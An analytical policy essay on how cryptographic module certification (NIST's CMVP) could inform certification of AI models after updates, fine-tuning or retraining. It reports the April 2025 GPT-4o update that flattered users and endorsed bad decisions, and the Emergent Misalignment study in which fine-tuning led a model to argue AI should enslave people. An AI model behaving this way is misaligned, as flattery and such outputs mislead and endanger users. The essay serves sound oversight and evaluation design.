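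An update must also meet all of NIST's current guidance, including whatever NIST has added since the original validation. NIST last revised that guidance on November 20, 2026, adding notes on environmental testing and random number generation. A vendor that wants to improve one feature may therefore have to rework others, which gives it a reason to delay improvements. Vendors that only fix a published vulnerability are exempt from nearly all the newer guidance so that they can release the fix quickly.

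### Platforms that no laboratory has tested

A vendor may itself affirm that a level 1 software library works on an additional platform, but only if the operating system is compatible and the source code needs no change. NIST makes no claim that the module operates correctly on that platform or that its keys are as strong as they should be, and the vendor must include that warning in the public security policy. Customers may move a module to a compatible platform in the same way, but the validation no longer applies if they change the code themselves.

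The warning about keys deserves attention, because a library on a platform with predictable random numbers would seem to work normally, as Infineon's did.

### How certificates end

A certificate lasts five years. The vendor can get another five for an unchanged module by submitting it as an update, but the module then has to meet the current guidance.

A module can also move to the historical list early if NIST retires one of its algorithms or if a module it contains becomes historical. One expired component can therefore end the active status of every module that contains it.

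Revocation is for more serious problems, usually a security flaw that only new code can fix, false information in the submission, or documentation errors that put users at risk. If a vendor reports a problem itself and proposes a date for the correction, NIST and the Canadian Centre may leave the certificate active until the corrected version is ready. This gives vendors a reason to report problems, but it also means that the active list can include a module that both governments know is faulty.

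### The wait for a certificate

Validating a new version of a module can take more than a year. The OpenSSL project, whose encryption library is used in much of the world's internet software, submitted version 3.1 of its module on December 29, 2023 (OpenSSL, 2024). It announced the certificate more than 14 months later, on March 11, 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025).

The next module, version 3.5, took about as long. It was released in April 2025 and received its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Laboratory testing and other preparation took the first six months, and OpenSSL (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had submitted version 3.5.4. The government's stage took the remaining 13 months. NIST allows limited changes during that stage, including fixes for vulnerabilities, and the certificate covered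 version 3.5.9.

The delay mattered because version 3.5 introduced ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Browsers were already using quantum-resistant key exchange, while agencies limited to validated modules had very few that supported it. Even in December 2026, only 23 of the 854 records in Hurst's database covered either algorithm. Six of the eight software certificates for ML-DSA dated from November.

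Agencies must then wait for the companies that build OpenSSL into their products to release updates. As Hurst points out, some manufacturers copy the library into their own programs, so updating OpenSSL on an agency's computers does not update the copies in those products.

Modules spend much of the validation process waiting for a reviewer. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a record compiled from NIST's public lists, one Intel module spent at least 341 days in the process. It waited 250 of those days for a review to begin, and the laboratory took another 40 to answer comments. That is only one module, but the queue is long. FedRAMP, the cloud authorization program, counted 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratories in July 2026, when 614 vendors had full certification to the new standard.

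The validation queue is slow enough that a product can change before its earlier version is certified. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 of the Go Cryptographic Module was still in review when version 1.26.0 already had its algorithm certificate.

NIST's first remedy was to issue interim validations, for which reviewers rely more on the laboratory's report and check less themselves. The vendor must make a further submission to extend the certificate from two years to five. NIST says interim validations have greatly sped up the work. The testing laboratory atsec complained in *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024) that less rigorous review gives less assurance, which partly defeats the purpose of certification. The complaint is correct, but the loss is probably modest. Government reviewers never repeat the laboratory's tests, so the interim process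 omits only a careful second reading of the report.

### The patched version or the certified one

Suppose a researcher publishes a serious flaw in version 1.2.0 of a certified library, and the vendor releases a corrected version 1.2.1 the next day. An agency can keep the certified version, which attackers now know how to exploit, or install the corrected one, which has no certificate.

NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated in August 2026) strongly recommends installing the fix and having a laboratory submit the corrected version soon afterwards. It leaves the decision to each agency, on the grounds that the CMVP has neither the information nor the authority to make it. Yet under NIST's own rules, data that an agency sends after installing the fix counts as unencrypted until the new certificate arrives.

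Until NIST validates the fix, the certificate covers the wrong version, 1.2.0, and agencies that haven't patched are the compliant ones. After validation, NIST normally removes version 1.2.0 from the certificate, and agencies that still haven't patched lose their coverage.

FedRAMP gave cloud providers a similar choice when the older FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical in September 2026. A provider whose new module was still awaiting validation could keep the old one or switch to the new one early, but had to record an open vulnerability either way. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not" help providers decide. Its policy of recognizing the "update stream" of a validated module is more useful, because it at least distinguishes a patched version of a tested product from an untested one.

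Vendors can avoid much of this problem by keeping the certified part small. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists vulnerabilities and whether each affects the validated module. Of eight that OpenSSL fixed in versions 3.0.1 to 3.0.4, it marks seven as not affecting the module and one as "maybe". Customers could install most of those fixes without changing the certified code. An AI model has no small part that could be certified separately, because the same weights produce all of its answers.

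### What automation is changing

NIST's longer-term remedy is to automate the paperwork. In May 2025, laboratories still had to email 10 of the 12 kinds of submission. Under the new system, a laboratory records its evidence in a fixed format that software can check for gaps and contradictions before a person reads it. By September 2024, a prototype server could generate a module's security policy from such data, according to atsec, which helps lead part of the project.

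Progress since then has been gradual. In October 2025, Lawlor (2025), from the laboratory that tested OpenSSL 3.5, described the system as a prototype that was not yet fully operational. In April 2026 the project published a draft guide by Celi and colleagues, which covers structured test evidence, standard methods of submission and new computing infrastructure, according to *New Publication*, an announcement by NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE). NIST took comments until June 1 and plans no further versions of the guide.

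Automation should help most with the wait for a reviewer. It helps less with requirements that call for judgment, such as deciding whether a written argument about a source of randomness is convincing. The most promising part for AI is a plan to connect the tests to vendors' development tools, so that every new version comes with new regression results. AI developers already run automated tests on each version, and a certifier could require them to run the certifier's tests as well.

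### Six ways to change an AI system

A CMVP laboratory can call a change irrelevant to security because the source code shows what the vendor altered. An AI laboratory could compare two sets of weights number by number and still not know which behaviors had changed. It has to work from the kind of change instead, and ask what has stayed fixed:

| Change | What stays the same | What may be different | A reasonable retest |
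|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware | Weights, instructions, tools | Small details of the calculation, and the software that runs the model | A sample of earlier tests, compared with the old results |
| New system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Weights, tools | Tone, refusals, priorities | All automated tests of behavior |
| New tool | Weights | What the model can do to other systems | Tests of the tool's limits, then of the model using it |
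| Fine-tuning | The model's design and most of its knowledge | Any behavior, including some unrelated to the new training | All tests of behavior, including tests by skilled attackers |
| Retraining from the start | Perhaps only the name | Everything | A full assessment |
| Release of the weights | The weights, at first | Who controls the safeguards and any further training | Tests without safeguards and after hostile fine-tuning, before the release |

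Moving a certified model to new hardware can cause problems. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a configuration error on some of its servers had made Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The models' weights had not changed. The CMVP's rule that a new platform needs its own tests makes sense for AI too, although a sample of the tests would usually be enough.

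A change to an AI system's instructions can matter more than a change to its hardware. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X after an update brought back some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause, so a certificate that covered only the model's weights would have stayed valid.

Giving a model tools changes the consequences of its mistakes. A model that misreads an invoice in a conversation gives a wrong answer, but the same model with access to a payment system sends money to the wrong company. The laboratory can test a limit on payments with great certainty, but it also has to test how the model behaves with the tool, because the model had no chance to misuse it before.

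Fine-tuning is the hardest of the six to judge by its size. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including some arguing that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. A laboratory that retested only the model's coding ability would have missed the harmful answers.

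Releasing a model's weights does not change the model, but nobody can reverse the release, so certification is useful only beforehand. NIST can revoke a cryptographic module's validation, and agencies must then stop using the module, but people who have downloaded a model can keep it, remove its safeguards and train it further.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An ordinary update to GPT-4o shows how a harmful change can pass good tests. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of the model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

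In an unusually frank explanation, OpenAI said it had combined several changes to the model's training that had each looked helpful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on those results, although some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

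A certification scheme that retested each version against a fixed list would probably have approved this one too, because flattery was not on the list. Under a rule like the CMVP's, any new weights would have counted as an uncertified version from the first day, and cautious buyers could have stayed with the old version, which OpenAI itself went back to. This works only if the developer keeps the old version available. OpenAI already let programmers choose dated versions of its models for their own software, but it switched ChatGPT users to the new one automatically.

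### The FRONTIER Act's trigger

A law that requires reassessment has to define which changes trigger it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a "substantial modification" to a model would require a new public disclosure. The bill defines this as a "significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model, and adding a feature.

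Read literally, this definition does not cover retraining. A developer that gives a model new weights but offers it through the same website, with the same features, has not changed how it deploys the model. The GPT-4o update was a change of this kind, although flattery is not one of the catastrophic risks the bill covers. The definition is also partly circular, because it is meant to determine when a developer must make an assessment, but a change counts only if it necessitates one.

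On the other hand, the bill's rule for counting a model's training computation includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) are themselves substantial modifications. A developer must also publish a report for each new model, so a retrained model with a new name would need one anyway, and the gap is limited to updates that keep the old name.

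The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial change. Because the criteria must fit the definition, the department could not easily add changes that do not affect deployment. Congress could close this gap by writing "trained or deployed". The developer's own safety framework would also explain how it decides whether a change is substantial, so the company would make the first judgment. In the CMVP, the laboratory makes that judgment, and the governments can overrule it and require a full submission.

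The bill also requires the verifier to file a supplemental report within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds. This requirement does not depend on the definition of a modification, so it could apply to a retrained model, but only once the verifier notices that the finding no longer holds. OpenAI was already withdrawing the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, so a supplemental report might have arrived after the update had been withdrawn.

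### Europe's trigger

Under guidelines for general-purpose AI models that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A model updated by its original developer still counts as the same model. The developer must keep assessing and reducing risks, but the update doesn't trigger a new outside assessment.

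A third is a very high bar. Suppose a model has 200 billion weights and its training took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for a modification is 10^25. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of one. If 6,000 examples of insecure code averaged 500 tokens each, fine-tuning on all of them once would take about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^6) = 3.6 × 10^18 operations.

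That is nearly three million times below the threshold, yet training on 6,000 such examples changed GPT-4o's answers on unrelated subjects. The threshold sensibly spares small companies the paperwork required of a model developer, but it is close to useless for measuring whether a model has become more dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act may have the opposite problem. It counts the computing power used in the original training run as well as in later changes, so a small company could arguably become a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning a very large open model. The bill's financial thresholds would exempt such a company from the heavier duties.

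### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different approach for medical devices that contain AI. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the agency to approve future changes together with the device. Its "predetermined change control plan" has three parts:

- a description of the changes it intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how customers will get the update;
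- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

For software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals, as long as it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fresh test set and raises no more false alarms than before. Only a version that meets those limits can go to hospitals without another application. If the manufacturer wants the software to look for tumors as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because that is a new use.

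The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. They need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a change does not count as substantial if the developer planned it and the first assessment covered it.

This approach suits an agency's letter-sorting model well. The plan could allow new hardware, small changes to the instructions and fine-tuning on recent letters, provided that each version passes the same statistical test. The approach might also have stopped the GPT-4o update. A plan that specified how OpenAI trained its updates would not have covered a new reward based on thumbs-up clicks, so the company would have needed permission regardless of the update's test scores.

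A general-purpose model is much harder to fit into such a plan. The FDA can tell whether a change keeps a device within its intended use, but people use chatbots for almost anything. Developers release new models mainly for their new capabilities, and often do not know all of those capabilities until training is over. A plan could cover the small updates between major models, which would still be a large share of all changes.

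### Developers that release models weeks apart

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only 29 days apart in late 2025. Imagine a developer with a slightly slower schedule, one new model every six weeks:

| Rule | Does it catch retraining under the same name? | Effect on a six-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| CMVP: any change to the code | Yes | At OpenSSL's pace, the newest certified model would be about 14 releases old |
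| FRONTIER Act: a significant change in deployment | Doubtful | About four releases between regular reports by the verifier |
| EU: a third of the original computing power | No, if the developer updates its own model | No delay, and no outside check before release |
| FDA: anything outside the approved plan | Yes | Fast for planned updates, slow for models with new abilities |

The CMVP would be too slow for AI systems. An agency restricted to models 14 releases behind the latest would soon ask for an exception, and an old model may also be easier to attack. An AI scheme would need to normally handle changes through something like the CMVP's quick route for vulnerability fixes, and reserve the full assessment for new generations of models.

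The FRONTIER Act would not slow a developer down, but its reports would always be partly about models that customers had stopped using. That drawback is limited because the verifier also examines the company's security and decision-making, which change more slowly than its models.

Frequent retesting also causes a statistical problem. Consider the letter-sorting test, in which a model passes if the upper 95% bound on its error rate is below 2%. With 2,000 letters, that means at most 29 errors. A model whose true error rate is exactly 2% has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits 14 such versions in 19 months, the chance that at least one gets through is up to

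1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%.

To bring that back down to 5%, the laboratory would have to lower the limit from 29 errors to 23. More good models would then fail. A version with a true error rate of 1.25% would pass the original test about 82% of the time, but the stricter one only about 39%. The laboratory can fix this by testing on more letters, with a new set each time so that the developer cannot tune the model to the old one. That is cheap when two employees can label a letter in a minute, but very expensive when each trial needs a skilled attacker.

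## Who should choose, pay and oversee the testers

In the CMVP, the vendor chooses which laboratory earns the fee for each test and retest. Vendors want certificates quickly and cheaply, so a laboratory that overlooks problems might attract more business than a strict one. Weil makes the same objection to private verifiers for AI and would rely on insurers instead. The CMVP tries to keep laboratories honest with independence rules, penalties and a government review of every report.

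### Independence rules for laboratories

*NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022), the accreditation handbook, bars an outside laboratory from having any financial interest in its testing work beyond its fees. The handbook covers several testing programs and allows a company to run its own laboratory if the laboratory is organizationally independent. NIST's manual for the CMVP is stricter. The laboratory may not own any part of the vendor, and the two must have completely separate management.

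Some laboratories belong to firms that also sell advice on getting certified. The handbook allows this but requires strict physical and electronic separation between the testers and the firm's consultants, product developers and anyone else who might unduly influence the result. Testers may also explain the standard to a vendor at any time, even while the vendor is designing the module. This prevents a lot of wasted work, but explaining a requirement easily turns into advising the vendor on how to meet it.

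Even with separate staff, one firm still earns both fees. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company, which collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. US law now bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. AI certifiers would need such a rule more than encryption laboratories do, because few people know how to find weaknesses in a frontier model, and developers will want to hire the same people to fix them.

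### Penalties for bad reports

Accreditors use every report a laboratory submits to keep testing its competence, but for years they had no system for classifying faults in the reports. NIST introduced penalty points because it was receiving a number of deficient reports.

| Problem with a submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Unusually large or complex, but without errors | 0 |
| Basic process error, such as a missing document | 1 |
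| Significant quality error, such as ignoring official guidance | 2 or 3 |
| Mishandling sensitive information, or submitting a report known to be incomplete to hold a place in the queue | 4 |
| A security flaw in the module, or deliberately false information about it | 5 |

If a laboratory collects 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends that the accreditation body suspend it. Two modules with security flaws add up to 10 points, and a third takes the laboratory past the limit. The CMVP can also assign points after certification, when someone finds a flaw that the laboratory missed.

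A suspended laboratory cannot submit new work, and the CMVP may freeze the reports that the laboratory already has in the queue. Suspension hurts the laboratory's other clients, who did nothing wrong, but it also gives vendors a reason to avoid careless laboratories. Poor reports also cost the laboratory money, because NIST charges extra for reviewing them.

All these penalties depend on someone noticing the problem. Government reviewers work from the laboratory's own account, though they do notice missing evidence. For example, Geomys, which maintains the Go Cryptographic Module, learned from NIST's comments on the module's source of randomness that the laboratory had apparently not asked for data that might be required. Geomys had relied on the laboratory's guidance because the relevant procedures did not seem to be public.

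Accreditors have one tool that does not depend on that account. They can give the laboratory a module with planted faults, and the laboratory must find the faults and identify the requirements they violate. But the laboratory knows it is being tested, so NIST would learn more if an apparently ordinary vendor occasionally submitted such a module.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their own testers comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

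The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of being on the factory's payroll.
- An independent technical team measured some of the same smokestacks again, without warning the auditor which ones.
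- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judging by these re-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit it had broken. Factories' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the normal differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors.

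The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The fixed fee was also high enough to cover a proper audit, and that alone may have produced part of the improvement.

### Does the CMVP have the same problem?

The Gujarat regulator had received the auditors' reports for years, but the problem could be measured only after someone took new readings at the smokestacks. CMVP reviewers are in a similar position because they read the laboratories' reports but do not repeat the tests. Some of the same corruption could exist in the program without their knowing it.

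There is good reason to think it has much less. In NIST's 2011 figures, laboratories found security flaws in 61% of modules, so they were not simply approving everything. Their incentives also differ from those of the Gujarat auditors. An auditor who reported high emissions exposed the client to punishment, whereas a laboratory that finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the vendor corrects it and still gets the certificate. Finding a flaw may even bring the laboratory more paid work.

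The temptation is stronger when a flaw is very expensive to fix. Such flaws are fairly unusual in encryption, where most fixes mean changing some code or documents. They could be common in AI, because fixing a dangerous tendency may mean retraining the model or delaying a release worth billions of dollars. An AI verifier's position would then be more like that of the Gujarat auditors than that of a CMVP laboratory.

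The table compares the Gujarat reforms with the CMVP and the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would license private verifiers.

| Gujarat reform | CMVP | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | No, the vendor chooses | No, the developer chooses |
| Central payment | No, the vendor pays | No, and Commerce writes the rules on conflicts of interest |
| Re-checks | Review of every report, but no routine repeat of the tests | Commerce may order a new assessment to reproduce a finding |
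| Reward for accuracy | Penalty points for bad work | Loss of the license if verified models turn out to be unsafe |

### The bill's rules on money

The bill sets stricter payment rules for a developer's yearly compliance auditor than for its licensed verifier. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making the auditor's pay depend on the results.

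The bill requires the verifier to be independent of the AI industry and leaves most of the details to the Commerce Department. The department's rules must require verifiers to report their funding sources and revenue, and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The section on verifiers does not itself ban payment that depends on results. Commerce should add that ban, because the verifier's opinion matters more than the auditor's.

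Even with a ban, developers would keep their main source of influence, because a developer could pay a strict verifier in full and hire a different one the following year. The section sets no minimum term for verifiers and does not restrict developers from dismissing them. "Independence from the AI industry" will also be hard to define for a company whose clients are all AI developers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers are and whether there are enough of them.

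### A market with a few very large clients

The bill's requirement to hire a verifier would probably apply to fewer than ten developers. That changes the incentives considerably. Suppose a tester gains *G* by hiding a problem, someone discovers this with probability *q*, and the tester then loses *F*. Hiding the problem does not pay if

*q* × *F* > *G*.

If an encryption laboratory could keep $100,000 of business by hiding a flaw, with a 10% chance of discovery, the threat of losing more than $1 million would be enough to deter it. A laboratory with dozens of clients could easily lose that much if it lost its accreditation.

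Suppose an AI verifier has three clients that each pay $30 million a year. With the same 10% chance of discovery, only a potential loss of more than $300 million would deter it from hiding a problem to keep one client for another year, but its entire revenue is $90 million a year. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a potential loss of just over $60 million would be enough. Many people would be honest anyway, but regulators should not count on it. When a verifier has so few clients, regulators have to rely more on frequent re-checks than on heavy penalties.

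The bill lets Commerce require an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. Such re-checks will work less well than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same smokestack again, because two honest verifiers may disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Commerce would learn more by having a second verifier check facts, such as whether a developer's monitoring system was running on the days the first report covered.

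Central payment should work well for AI. The bill already has Commerce charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could set up a similar fee to pay verifiers. Developers would still pay, but they could not reward a lenient verifier with a larger contract.

Random assignment transfers less well to AI. With eight developers and three verifiers, some pairs would have conflicts of interest, and a verifier needs months to learn how one developer's systems work. Much of the benefit in Gujarat probably came from factories being unable to replace a strict auditor. Commerce could give verifiers the same protection by appointing each one for a fixed term, perhaps three years, during which only the department could remove it.

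### When a verifier gets it wrong

Under the bill, a verifier can lose its license if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, but people harmed would have very little chance of getting compensation from it. They could sue only over a death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by willful misconduct, and the law would treat its conduct as not willful if it met its obligations under the bill and followed Commerce's rules. Victims would also need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the verifier's documents before a court had considered a motion to dismiss.

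The exception does not cover property damage. If a model destroyed $5 billion worth of equipment in a cyberattack that hurt nobody, the owners could recover nothing from the verifier, even one that had deliberately hidden the weakness.

There is a case for some protection from lawsuits, because a company with $90 million in revenue cannot pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of ruin might keep careful people out of the business. But the bill protects much more than honest mistakes. Congress could allow lawsuits for gross negligence and cap the damages at, say, ten times the verifier's annual fee from that developer. The verifier in this example would then risk up to $300 million, enough to make its owners and insurers care about the quality of its work.

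### What METR saw and what it could publish

A tester also depends on its client for information, even when the client doesn't pay it, as a recent assessment of Anthropic shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Their goal was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

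METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says it took no payment. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. One measure of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

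Readers cannot fully check how METR got from this wide range to its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. Much of the evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might well have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

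METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked these rights, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence there was.

The access also let METR disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that an unpaid evaluator working inside a company can still criticize it. But it is only one case, and Anthropic had invited METR in and could choose not to invite it again.

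### Confidential evidence without a settled standard

The CMVP also keeps most of the evidence confidential, but this causes few complaints because the standard is settled. A buyer who knows what the laboratory had to check can understand the result without seeing the source code.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is not yet a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims an outsider could verify. While the methods are this immature, Cotra argues, other researchers need to see the evidence so they can criticize the reasoning and develop better standards. Cotra is right that an auditor's approval means little without an agreed test. But some of the evidence would help competitors or attackers, so publishing everything is not realistic.

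Some evidence has to stay secret, and it would help to have government officials read it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce and the Attorney General could see a verifier's full report and its supporting material. The developer could redact the public version only as far as reasonably necessary to protect things like trade secrets and security, and that version would have to include a description and justification of what was removed. Federal or state officials could challenge a redaction, and Commerce would have 30 days to rule.

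The public might not see much more than it saw of METR's assessment, because information that helps competitors is a typical trade secret. Under the bill, the reports that Commerce receives are also exempt from public records requests. But somebody outside the company and the verifier could at least check whether the evidence supported the conclusion, as CMVP reviewers do with a laboratory's report.

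A certificate would give the tester more power to insist on access. If an encryption vendor refuses to show its source code, the laboratory cannot complete the required tests, and the vendor gets no certificate. METR had no such power because Anthropic could sell its products regardless of the result.

For now, developers also decide who counts as independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. These are sensible criteria. Anthropic has started to give METR "employee-like access" and works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. But in December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to corporate customers. A CMVP laboratory in Accenture's position would have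 to keep its testers strictly separate from the people doing that work. An outside accreditor should decide whether the separation is adequate, because neither company can judge it impartially.

### What Canada contributes

A government that oversees the testers may have interests of its own. The CMVP addresses this by having two governments share the oversight. Before the program, each government office that wanted encryption had to assess products itself, without common requirements. Every office needed its own experts, and vendors had to go through a separate evaluation with each office. The program replaced these separate evaluations with one set of tests for both countries.

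The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is the Canadian certification authority. Its staff review laboratory reports, and its program manager makes decisions jointly with NIST's. One of the four people who wrote the accreditation handbook works there. The Canadian team is small; around 2015 it had five people, three of them reviewers.

With one set of tests and one certificate, vendors can sell validated modules to both the US and Canadian governments. The US market is the stronger incentive, because US agencies must buy validated modules while Canada only recommends that its departments do so. Sharing the program gives Canada influence over products that it could hardly get alone, because few vendors would pay for separate tests to reach such a small market.

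A second government's review of the laboratory's report helps buyers, but it can catch only flaws that the report's evidence reveals. Suppose that evidence is enough to reveal 60% of the flaws the laboratory missed, and each government's reviewer spots 70% of those. One reviewer would catch 42% of the missed flaws (0.6 × 0.7). Two would catch about 55% if their mistakes are independent (0.6 × (1 − 0.3²)). Adding more reviewers could never raise this above 60%, because the report contains no evidence of the remaining flaws. To find those, a government would have to repeat some of the tests.

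Having a second government involved also makes political interference harder. Neither government can normally certify a module alone, and they decide together whether a flaw is serious enough to revoke a certificate. The US center that tests AI models has no such partner. In June, White House officials reportedly told it to pause public reports on its reviews. If a second government had jointly owned those reviews, it could have objected and perhaps published them itself.

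Canada is still the junior partner. The program uses a US federal standard, a US body accredits the laboratories, and NIST runs the public list. Canada could refuse to sign a certificate, but it could not easily keep the program going if the United States withdrew.

Joint review also excludes modules covered by US arms-export rules. NIST handles these alone, and their public entries omit the names of the vendor and the module.

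### Recognizing another country's certificate

Under the Common Criteria scheme for security products, more countries accept each certificate, but they cooperate less closely. About 30 countries belong to an arrangement dating from 1998. Some run their own certification programs, and the others only accept certificates. A company has its product evaluated in one member country, and the rest recognize the result without reviewing the evidence again.

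The arrangement originally required members to accept each other's results for the first four of the scheme's seven assurance levels. Since 2014, it has covered only the first two, unless the product meets a detailed set of requirements that member countries wrote together. The narrower rule makes sense because deep evaluations depend heavily on the evaluators' skill and judgment, and countries can more easily accept another country's result when the tests leave little room for judgment.

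| | CMVP | Common Criteria | US and UK tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 2 | About 30 | 2 |
| What they share | The program and its certificates | Acceptance of each other's certificates | Methods and findings |
| Who decides whether a product passes | Both governments | The country that certifies it | Nobody, as there is no pass mark |
| Main weakness | Both must agree | One country's mistake spreads to the others | Buyers get no verdict |

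### Joint tests of AI models

The US and UK governments have already tested AI models together. Their AI safety institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and published two joint evaluations that year. The first, in November, was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, in December, was of OpenAI's o1. Both covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For the o1 evaluation, the US institute gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

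Each institute brought tests the other lacked, and the developers had to arrange access for only one project. The same saving in effort led the US and Canada to share a program. But the reports compared models with one another and did not assess whether either tested model was fit for release.

A larger group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first exercise, the US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Countries would have to agree on such details before they could accept each other's findings, as the members of Common Criteria had to for security products.

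In December 2025, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name reflects its current work of developing measurement methods and publishing guidance. The network issues no certificates, and its members have not agreed to accept one another's results.

### Could governments share an AI certificate?

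The strongest argument for a shared certificate is the shortage of experts. If public bodies need hundreds of people to test frontier models, as Stein and colleagues estimate, few countries can hire enough on their own. Developers would also prefer one demanding evaluation to ten overlapping ones. Customers in other countries would find a certificate easier to trust if two governments had signed it.

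The CMVP's experience suggests that any delays from joint oversight would be manageable. The program's long waits come largely from a shortage of reviewers, and a second government adds reviewers. Two governments would disagree more often about AI, because they may weigh a model's benefits and risks differently. They could avoid most of these disputes by jointly certifying facts, such as how well a developer protects its weights, and each deciding for itself what to allow.

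Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The US and Britain have shared nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958, so they could test together whether a model gives useful help with building a nuclear bomb. They could not do this in a ten-member network. Export controls can also cut off an ally's access without warning. Under the terms of June's order against Anthropic, British government testers would have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A joint program would need a standing exemption from these controls for the partner's staff.

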